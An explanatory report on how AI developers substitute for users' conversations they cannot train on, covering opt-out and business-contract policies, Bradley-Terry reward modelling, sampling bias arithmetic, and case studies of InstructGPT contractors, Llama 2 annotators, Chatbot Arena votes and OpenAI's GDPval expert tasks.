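# Substitutes for missing user conversations in AI training: contractor, licensed, synthetic and reweighted data

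## Whose conversations are missing, and what a substitute must recover

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train new models partly on deployment logs, the records of real users' conversations with released AI systems. These logs show what people use chatbots for, in their own wording, and how they react to the replies. But developers are not allowed to train on all of these logs. Contracts usually keep business customers' conversations out, and many consumers can opt out. The consent gap is the difference between everyone who uses a system and those whose logs the developer may use for training. The missing users are those whose logs are off limits, and substitute data is any data a developer uses in place of their conversations or judgments.

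A developer missing some users' conversations might pay contractors to judge answers, buy sample work from professionals, license a bankrupt company's records, have a language model invent conversations, or give some of the remaining users more weight than others. Whether any of these works depends on who is missing, why they are missing, and what the developer hopes to recover.

### How a chat becomes training data

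A conversation can enter training in more than one way. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, describes one. Human reviewers read a subset of chats, mark replies that are low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to improve its models. A developer can also keep only the user's request, have a model write two new answers, and pay someone to pick the better one. Or the developer can study the logs to learn which subjects and languages come up, then collect matching data elsewhere.

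All of these routes begin with a real request. When a group's logs can't be used, every route loses that group's requests, even where people outside the group would have done the judging and rewriting.

### Who drops out

The broadest survey of the rules, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), covers six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. King, Klyman and colleagues coded 28 privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default and typically exclude enterprise customers, which they call a two-tiered system.

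The qualifier "appear" is needed because Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, under which Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as unspecified. They are also inconsistent about Google, which their text groups with Meta as lacking a clear way to opt out but their table credits with one. Google's current notice does offer a switch. Anthropic changed its policy while the study was under way. From 25 September 2025, it could train on consumers' chats unless they disabled the setting, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms.

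The developers' pages mostly confirm this. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on conversations in ChatGPT and tasks in Codex, its coding tool, unless the user opts out. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* presents the same arrangement as a choice, saying that Anthropic uses chats if the user allows it. Google may train on a user's Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on.

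For business customers, the default is not to train on their conversations. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (the interface through which other companies build on its models) unless the organisation opts in. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for Claude for Work and the Anthropic API. Google does the same for Workspace accounts managed by an employer, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*. In these cases management decides for the whole staff. Whether an employee's conversations are missing depends heavily on the kind of work she does and little on her taste in answers.

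Rating a reply with thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's opt-out from training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. This includes business customers' conversations, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the rating buttons. With Keep Activity off, feedback to Google includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with uploads and material from connected apps. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compared five consumer chatbots in 2026 and found that at least two providers let a single click override an account-level opt-out without warning the user.

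These rated conversations are a poor sample of the missing users, because they come from people who bother to rate, at moments when a reply pleased or annoyed them enough to click.

Microsoft publishes an unusually specific list of the people whose data it leaves out. Microsoft does not train Copilot, its consumer chatbot, on data from:

- people who sign in with an organisation's account
- people who use Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps on a personal or family subscription
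- people who are not signed in
- signed-in users under 18
- users who have opted out
- anyone in Brazil, China outside Hong Kong, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam

Companies also change which data they exclude from training. King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files in 2025; its current rules include them. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Google announced in the summer of 2026 that it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out.

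Where people live also affects whether they can refuse to have their data used for AI training. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on EU users' exchanges with Meta AI, and that people in the EU could object to its use of their public data. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardized legal right to opt out of AI training, unlike people in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

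No developer has published the rate at which consumers opt out. King and colleagues argue that most people will not opt out unless the product prompts them or makes it easy, but they base this on general research about defaults, not a count of users. People's reasons are slightly better documented. Some ChatGPT users interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) left training on because opting out in the settings would have meant losing their chat history. OpenAI had a form that let users opt out and keep their history, but it had put the link in a help article. Another participant thought OpenAI should leave his data alone because he paid for the product. Many wanted to be able to opt out even though nothing they had shared worried them.

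Those interviews are old, and OpenAI has changed its controls since. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, turning off training does not delete a user's chats. Google still ties training to chat history. With Keep Activity off, new chats do not appear in the user's activity, and connections to services such as Google Workspace stop working. Christakis argues that this pushes people with ongoing work drafts or personal problems to leave the setting on. If he is right, the users missing from Gemini's data are disproportionately people with short, self-contained requests, and opting out depends on how people use Gemini as well as how much they care about privacy.

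People who avoid the product altogether fall outside the consent gap, because they are not users, but a developer that wants to serve the whole public lacks their requests too. Partial avoidance is harder to detect. Someone who allows training may still open a Temporary Chat in ChatGPT or an Incognito chat in Claude for a medical question, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on those. Google and Microsoft both advise users to keep confidential material out of their chats. The logs of consenting users are therefore also incomplete, probably on the subjects that people consider most private.

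### Requests, behaviour and preferences

Suppose that a hospital administrator, using a chatbot under her employer's contract, pastes in a staff rota and asks which night shifts lack cover. The reply leaves out two part-time nurses. She points this out, gets a corrected version and asks for a printable table. She likes short answers. The developer may not train on any of this conversation, and a substitute could try to recover three separate things.

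A substitute must recover three things about the missing users. The first is what they ask, which is statistically the distribution of their requests, or how often each subject, language and type of task occurs. This includes the distribution tail, meaning the rare requests, behaviours and preferences in a population, and the rota problem may well be one of these rare requests. The second is how they behave over several turns, meaning the probability of each next message given the conversation so far. The administrator corrected the chatbot, but someone else might have rephrased the question or given up. The third is which answers they prefer, meaning the probability that a missing user, shown two answers to the same request, picks one over the other.

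A substitute that recovers one of these may not recover the others. A professional who writes rota problems to order may get the request right but never show how an administrator responds to a missing nurse. A contractor who compares two answers to the rota problem supplies their own preference rather than the administrator's. Licensed company records might contain the rota and the emails about it but no messages to a chatbot.

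The three also interact. If people who ask for legal drafts want more caution than people who ask for recipes, losing the legal requests lowers the average preference for caution in the logs, even if everyone would agree on which of any two answers is better.

### How preferences become a score

A preference label is a record that someone judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. Developers collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers and whose scores then guide further training of the chatbot. To get from choices to scores they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B for a prompt x depends only on the difference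 between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A difference of 1 means about 73%. During training, each label contributes a loss, a penalty that the training procedure tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one, and grows when it scores the rejected answer higher.

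This formula has no term for who the judge is. If 70% of the labels for a prompt favour A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model therefore learns the share of labels favouring each response, regardless of who supplied them. It combines the preferences of two groups with opposite tastes into one middling score, and it reflects the tastes of a group that supplied no labels only if they resemble those of people who did.

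A thumbs-up shows only that the user approved of the one answer they saw, so the developer still has to find or generate a second answer and assume that the user would have liked it less.

### Why the reason for being missing matters

Suppose that lawyers opt out more often than students and that lawyers prefer cautious answers. If the lawyers who stay like caution as much as those who leave, the developer can correct for the missing lawyers. It knows, or can find out, that lawyers are scarce in its logs, so it can give each remaining lawyer a larger importance weight, a number that makes an example count for more or less so that the sample resembles the target population. This correction assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who are missing and those who are present have the same preferences. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", a confusing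 name because being missing may still depend heavily on profession, country or age.

Suppose instead that lawyers opt out because they dislike the chatbot's chatty manner. The lawyers who remain mind it least, so giving them extra weight amplifies an opinion that is unrepresentative of lawyers. These users are missing "not at random", meaning that their absence is related to their preferences. Recording more user characteristics may help if some of them correlate with the dislike. But researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether they have recorded enough of these characteristics, because the logs don't contain the missing users' preferences.

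Real opt-outs probably mix the two. An employer's contract is a recorded reason. Irritation with the product usually is not.

Even a perfect record of why users are missing is no use without overlap, which means that every kind of missing user also appears, at least sometimes, in the usable data. Formally, users with any combination of characteristics found among the missing must have an above-zero probability of being present. Microsoft's list breaks this condition. Microsoft records the country but trains on no conversations from Brazil, so there are no Brazilian users to weight. The developer has to assume that people elsewhere, perhaps Portuguese speakers in Portugal, can stand in for them, or bring in outside data. Thin overlap is a milder problem. If two lawyers represent a thousand, the estimate depends too heavily on those two people's habits.

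Business use may be only partly missing from the consumer logs. Some people do office work on personal accounts, so those logs may include ordinary business requests. Requests that depend on a company's internal systems may appear only in conversations covered by business contracts.

A gold sample, a small set of trusted data from the people one wants to represent, can settle the matter because it can be used to check or correct other data. But it is hard to get one from people who have refused to share their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, obtained their explicit consent, and collected their exported conversations along with a survey about their habits and demographics. They compared these users with those in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from about 2.6 million users.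 The study shows that some people will share their real histories when researchers ask them properly. But the donors are volunteers, and people who give strangers their chat history may differ in relevant ways from people who turned off training. A developer could instead ask its missing users for less, such as comparing pairs of answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. That would yield a gold sample of their preferences, but not of their requests or behaviour.

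### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any substitute. Deployment logs cover 60% of a chatbot's users, and 70% of those users prefer answer A to answer B. Among the missing 40%, only 40% prefer A. Across all users the true share is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

The logs alone give an estimate of 70%, which is 12 points above the true figure of 58%, and collecting more logs does not correct this error. With labels from 1,000 randomly chosen users in the logs, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.4 points. With labels from a million users, it falls to 0.05 points, but the estimate stays near 70%.

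Suppose a substitute estimates the missing users' preference for A at 55%. That is wrong by 15 points, but the combined estimate becomes 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 55% = 64%, and its error falls from 12 points to 6.

In general, let m be the missing share of users, p the true preference among the missing, and q the substitute's estimate of it. If the logs measure everyone else correctly, then

error = m × (q − p)

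Using the logs alone is equivalent to setting q to the preference in the logs, because ignoring the missing users amounts to assuming that they resemble the users who are present. A substitute is therefore worth having if it is closer to the truth than that assumption, even if it is inaccurate. In the example, any estimate between 10% and 70% improves on using the logs alone. An estimate of 5% would be worse than no substitute, since it would bring the total down to 44%.

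How much an error matters depends on how the developer uses the data. In Bradley-Terry terms, A's true lead over B is a score difference of 0.32, compared with 0.85 in the logs and 0.58 in the substitute. A leads in all three, so the errors don't matter to a developer who only wants the more popular answer, but training that uses the size of the lead would favor A too strongly. The logs would wrongly show A as more popular only if fewer than 20% of the missing users preferred A.

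A substitute can also get the overall percentage right while being wrong about the groups within it. Suppose the missing users form two equal groups, and 10% of one and 70% of the other prefer A. A substitute that estimates 40% for both groups matches the overall percentage but is off by 30 points for each group.

Only the developer can count the missing share, because nobody publishes opt-out rates. The share also depends on whether one counts users or conversations. If each missing user holds twice as many conversations as each user in the logs, the missing users account for 57% of conversations, and the true preference per conversation is about 53%.

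Even a small gold sample can greatly reduce the error. If 100 missing users, drawn at random, state their preferences, the standard error for their group is about 5 points. Because the group makes up 40% of users, this adds only about 2 points of uncertainty to the total, compared with the 12-point error that remains with a million logs. But a random sample is hard to get. If half of the people approached decline to answer, and they are the ones who most dislike answer A, the gold sample has its own consent gap.

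## InstructGPT: contractors' judgments in place of customers'

A developer that doesn't know which answers its customers prefer can pay other people to judge the answers. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT was built from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. For example, when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story requests.

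*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this in three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered further prompts, and training reinforced the answers the reward model scored highly.

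### Whose prompts OpenAI used

Most of the prompts came from API customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing its models. Customers saw an alert that OpenAI could train on their prompts whenever they switched to one of these versions. The missing users are customers who used the API in production, meaning inside working products. OpenAI left them out because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how production requests differed from Playground requests, but a finished product probably sends a model different prompts from those a person types when trying it out.

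OpenAI also took at most about 200 prompts per customer, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, and filtered out training prompts that contained personal information. That filter would probably have removed a staff rota that listed nurses by name.

At the start, the API supplied too few suitable prompts because people rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI asked contractors to write some. For some prompts, contractors could invent any task, as long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction and several example questions and answers. They also wrote prompts for uses that people had described in their applications to the API's waitlist. To keep the applicants anonymous, one contractor first turned the applications into vague, general tasks.

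The prompts based on applications stood in for requests that did not exist yet. They kept the subject of the applicant's planned use but not the applicant's wording or details.

| Training set | What contractors added | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

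Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations (11,295) and 20% of those for the reward model. The 11,295 prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because OpenAI made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different examples to it.

The contractors' prompts looked quite different from the customers'. In the demonstration data, their median length was 324 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 67 for customers' prompts. The answers to the contractors' prompts were shorter, with a median of 18 tokens compared with 39. The attached examples probably explain much of this. But a model trained only on the contractors' prompts would have seen few of the short, bare requests that customers typed.

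The contractors' demonstrations still worked slightly better than public datasets, a cheaper substitute. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, contractors rated both models slightly below the one trained on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues thought one reason was that public collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

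### How OpenAI chose and instructed the judges

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. It also graded the answers they wrote to delicate prompts, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

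So the researchers' preferences influenced the data before labelling began. A candidate who ranked answers as customers would, but differently from OpenAI's staff, was less likely to be hired.

The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In borderline cases during evaluation, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". They had to imagine being the customer without knowing where the answer would appear or what it was for.

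For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which produced 6 to 36 preference labels. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When several contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed 72.6% of the time.

Disagreement among contractors limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If two randomly chosen contractors agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single contractor's choice at most 84% of the time. It would match only 73% of the time if contractors were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. OpenAI's reward models matched the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time.

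### A test on new contractors

To check whether InstructGPT had learned the quirks of the 40 contractors who trained it, OpenAI hired others from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the original team did, at 77.3%, so the screening did not appear to make the original team more unanimous.

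In another experiment, the researchers divided the original team of screened contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models were slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels were left out of training, at 69.6% compared with 72.4% for the rest.

These results show that what the model learned carries over to other contractors, but not that it carries over to customers. The new contractors were also doing paid work on prompts that other people had written. If paid judges in general reward answers that look thorough at a quick reading, both teams would do so and the test would not reveal it. The evaluation prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, but contractors still decided which answers were better. In the notation of the earlier worked example, OpenAI compared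 one estimate of q with another and did not measure p, the preferences of the people it wanted to represent.

The headline result also relies on contractors' judgments rather than customers'. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Customers would probably have noticed the difference too, since the margin is wide and GPT-3 often failed to do the task at all. The result is weaker evidence of which of two competent answers customers would prefer, because taste matters more there.

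Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misread what a user intended. They wrote that they had aligned the model with the contractors' preferences, which were influenced by the instructions and by being paid for the work. They had also aligned it with their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions, and indirectly with those of the customers whose prompts they used. They did not consider these customers representative. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority, and building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

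### Llama 2: buying the requests as well

Meta paid people to write requests as well as judge answers for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports 1,418,091 purchased comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected new comparisons every week because a reward model loses accuracy when the chatbot starts giving kinds of answers that were not in the reward model's training data.

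Meta used the strength of each preference in training. It subtracted a margin m inside the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) − m)

The margin was large when one answer was rated "significantly better" and small when the two were nearly equal, so the reward model had to score clearly unequal answers further apart.

Meta also bought demonstrations, stopping at 27,540 after finding that a smaller set of good ones worked better than millions of examples from outside datasets. The paper states that the demonstrations contain no Meta user data. It does not say this about the comparisons, but the annotators wrote the prompts for those themselves. A secondary source, *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), makes the same claim about all the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

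OpenAI had real requests, but the people who judged the answers had not made those requests. Meta's annotators knew exactly what they meant by their prompts, but they wrote them for pay and had no use for the answers. Purchased requests can be more realistic when professionals draw them from their own work, as they did for OpenAI's GDPval test. But comparisons collected Meta's way don't show how often real users make any particular request.

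### Judging someone else's request

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Their votes can be compared with the judgments of people who didn't write the prompts. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's researchers gave 160 randomly chosen comparisons to graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who checked the answers against outside sources before choosing. The students agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models. They agreed with each other 90% of the time on one pair of models and 79% on the other.

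This is fairly reassuring for ordinary questions. But the voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and they had chosen to submit their prompts to a public test.

Outsiders seem to do worse when the best answer depends on who is asking. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed with one another on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts and 40% for prompts tailored to a particular user. The sample was tiny and the second figure has a margin of error of 43 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The paper plausibly attributes the drop to judges having to track a user's particular requirements and choose on behalf of someone whose tastes they might not share. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators judged which of two systems "the user" would find more satisfying. Two annotators gave the same verdict 47% of the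 time, or 65% when neither called a tie, so at least one of them was often wrong about the user.

People also have trouble reading one another in simpler tasks. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45. This may not carry over to chatbot answers, but it suggests that readers miss part of what writers mean.

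None of these figures should be measured against 100%, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The hospital administrator herself might choose the other answer next week, so a substitute for her need not predict every choice she makes.

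*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used real users' reactions as the standard. The reactions were likes and dislikes from users of a large Chinese assistant who had joined a programme that let researchers study their logs. A reward model trained on about 17,000 of these reactions predicted others from the programme with 77% accuracy. Five human experts then compared pairs of answers, one that the model had scored as good and one as bad, and preferred the "good" one 83% of the time.

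The 83% figure measures how often experts agreed with a model of the users, not with the users themselves, and it covers only 30 pairs, which the researchers had selected using the model's own outputs. The likes and dislikes also came from unusual moments. Users clicked dislike in 65 of 40,000 sampled sessions. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 5,000 rated conversations with a different kind of assistant, where ratings clustered at 1 and 5 out of 5.

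### What users miss

When annotators and users disagree, the users may be wrong. The Arena researchers found that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, also won fewer of the voters' comparisons against a small Llama 2 model (81%) than of the students' (87% to 89%).

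However, the students agreed with each other about 15 points more often than with the voters in the comparisons with Llama 2, but only 1 point more often in those with GPT-3.5. If careful checking exposes errors that voters miss, it evidently matters much more for some pairs of answers than for others. The researchers also noted that many of the disagreements between the students involved prompts with no correct answer.

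Expert labels improve on users' votes when the user has made a factual mistake. Someone who votes for a false answer about a drug dose presumably wanted a true one, so the expert's choice serves that person better than their own vote did. But a user who votes for the shorter of two correct answers hasn't made a mistake, and an expert who prefers the longer one is only substituting their own taste for the user's.

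Careful checking also takes a lot of time. The Berkeley students spent three to five minutes on each comparison. At that rate, a collection the size of Meta's would take at least 70,000 hours. Long conversations are even harder to check. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which looked for failures in real chatbot conversations, reports that a thorough review of one transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

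### Guidelines and demographics

A contractor who knew exactly what users wanted would still have to follow the developer's rules. OpenAI told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction partly caused the hedging, but they did not test this by changing the instruction.

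Meta's data offers a rough measurement. The company gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each kind of label. The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of the choices made under the helpfulness guidelines, and the safety model predicted 56.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of that difference comes from the prompts, because safety annotators had to write prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Meta also discarded every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people prefer safer answers. That may be a sensible rule for a chatbot, but it means the data cannot show how often people prefer the unsafe answer.

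There is little evidence about who the contractors were. OpenAI sent them a voluntary survey, and 19 answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI said it could not legally hire on demographic criteria. Ouyang and colleagues published no matching survey of customers, so nobody can calculate how far the two groups differed or how much any difference changed the model. The data was also at least 96% English, and contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

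Meta found that annotations from different vendors also led to markedly different model performance, though it did not say which characteristics of the workers or their training were responsible.

### Annotators who use language models

Paid workers can now use a chatbot to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested whether workers were doing this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. They then trained a classifier to identify summaries written by a language model, using human summaries from an earlier study and summaries they generated with ChatGPT.

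The classifier attributed 15 of the 46 summaries (33%) to a language model under a strict threshold and 21 (46%) under a looser one. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals around the two estimates run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

This was a writing task chosen partly because a chatbot makes it easy, so the rate does not apply directly to people picking the better of two answers. It is more relevant to the prompts and demonstrations that developers buy. The figure is also from June 2023, and both chatbots and workers' habits have changed since. Common countermeasures include telling workers not to use chatbots, turning off copy and paste, and showing the task as an image. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) concludes that these can reduce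 chatbot use without eliminating it.

Checking whether annotators agree with one another may not expose a worker who secretly uses a chatbot, because that worker could look unusually reliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers who could not copy and paste agreed with the coders less often. In the persona study, too, language models matched the paid annotators more often than the annotators matched one another.

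The resulting labels would contain the chatbot's errors about users. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether users had liked or disliked an answer, and all of them were biased towards predicting "liked". The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89% of the answers that users had liked but only 62% of those they had disliked. The most common complaint about disliked answers was that they were too long.

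## GDPval: buying expert work in place of business users' requests

Meta's annotators invented their prompts and had no use for the answers. A developer that wants realistic office tasks can instead pay professionals to supply them from their own jobs. An accountant who has closed a company's books every month for ten years knows which files the job requires and what a usable result looks like. Her employer's contract with the chatbot provider keeps her conversations out of training, but it doesn't stop her from selling her knowledge of the work.

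Business contracts can keep much of a profession's requests out of training data. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train on business data by default, including data from ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and ChatGPT Edu. Requests from hospital and school staff therefore reach the training data only through personal accounts or institutions that opt in. Purchased work is the closest substitute because it comes from people who have done the same jobs.

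OpenAI bought expert work for GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks are meant for testing models rather than training them.

### From GDP figures to tasks

OpenAI chose the occupations from US economic statistics, not from its customers' requests (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). It took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and within each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify these, the researchers had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, classify as digital or not every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Digital tasks had to make up at least 60% of an occupation's work, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

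The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The experts' former employers include Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice.

Each expert wrote a request and produced the deliverable, the finished work that answers it. About two-thirds of the public tasks came with reference files such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings. One industrial engineer praised the redesign tasks, which supplied measured drawings and made visibility and walking distances matter.

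OpenAI's models then screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that looked too simple, such as a five-minute task, but the experts could overrule them. A general reviewer checked the task against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough. Every task received at least three human reviews, with an average of five.

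This process favours long assignments that make sense outside the firm they came from. The median task would take an expert four hours. The hospital administrator's question about uncovered night shifts would probably have failed the first screening, because someone with the rota could answer it in minutes.

### Who judged the work

OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of the tasks. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared a model's deliverable for each task with the human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three people graded every attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so each model needed roughly 2,000 hours or more of expert time. Few organisations can afford this, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do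 at work*.

The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable a model had made. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of these 2025 models, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of its deliverables.

To make grading cheaper, OpenAI trained an automatic grader to imitate the experts. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For a human verdict H and an automatic verdict A,

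agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The automatic grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time on this measure, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Because the measure gives half credit for a tie, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader's margin over that score was at most three-quarters of the experts' margin. It did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

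An experienced nurse is a better stand-in for a hospital's chatbot users than a generalist contractor, at least for judging whether a care plan is safe and complete. But she is still judging another person's request. The experts' disagreement shows that an occupation has no single standard of good work, so a developer that hires two or three people from it may learn mostly about their tastes.

### Using a test to improve a model

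GDPval exposed faults that business users would also have met, without using customer logs. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI eliminated them without further training, by writing a longer prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. Together with other improvements from the prompt, this raised GPT-5's win rate in comparisons by 5 percentage points.

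When a prompt isn't enough, the developer needs training data, and training on the test tasks would spoil them as a test. Buying more tasks is expensive. OpenAI valued the average GDPval task at $391, using the median wage for each occupation, so paying people to do all 1,320 once would cost about $517,000. That excludes reviewing and grading, and OpenAI notes that people this experienced probably earn more than the median.

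OpenAI calls its 220 public tasks a "gold subset", but they are not a gold sample of the missing users in the sense used earlier, because OpenAI selected the experts who wrote them for their careers and not at random from its business customers. The evidence from GDPval is therefore about professionals whom OpenAI hired, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not compare their requests with those that business customers send.

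### Real files from past jobs

In January 2026 WIRED reported, from internal documents and presentations, that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs (summarised in Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*). As in GDPval, each submission included a request, such as a manager's instructions, and the deliverable. OpenAI wanted the actual document, spreadsheet, slides or code, not a summary of it. It also accepted invented examples if they realistically showed how someone would respond at work.

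Accounts differ on why OpenAI asked contractors to upload real-world work. The internal document that WIRED quoted describes measuring how well models perform on the tasks, which is evaluation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the uploads are for both training and evaluation, but the instructions it quotes mention only measurement.

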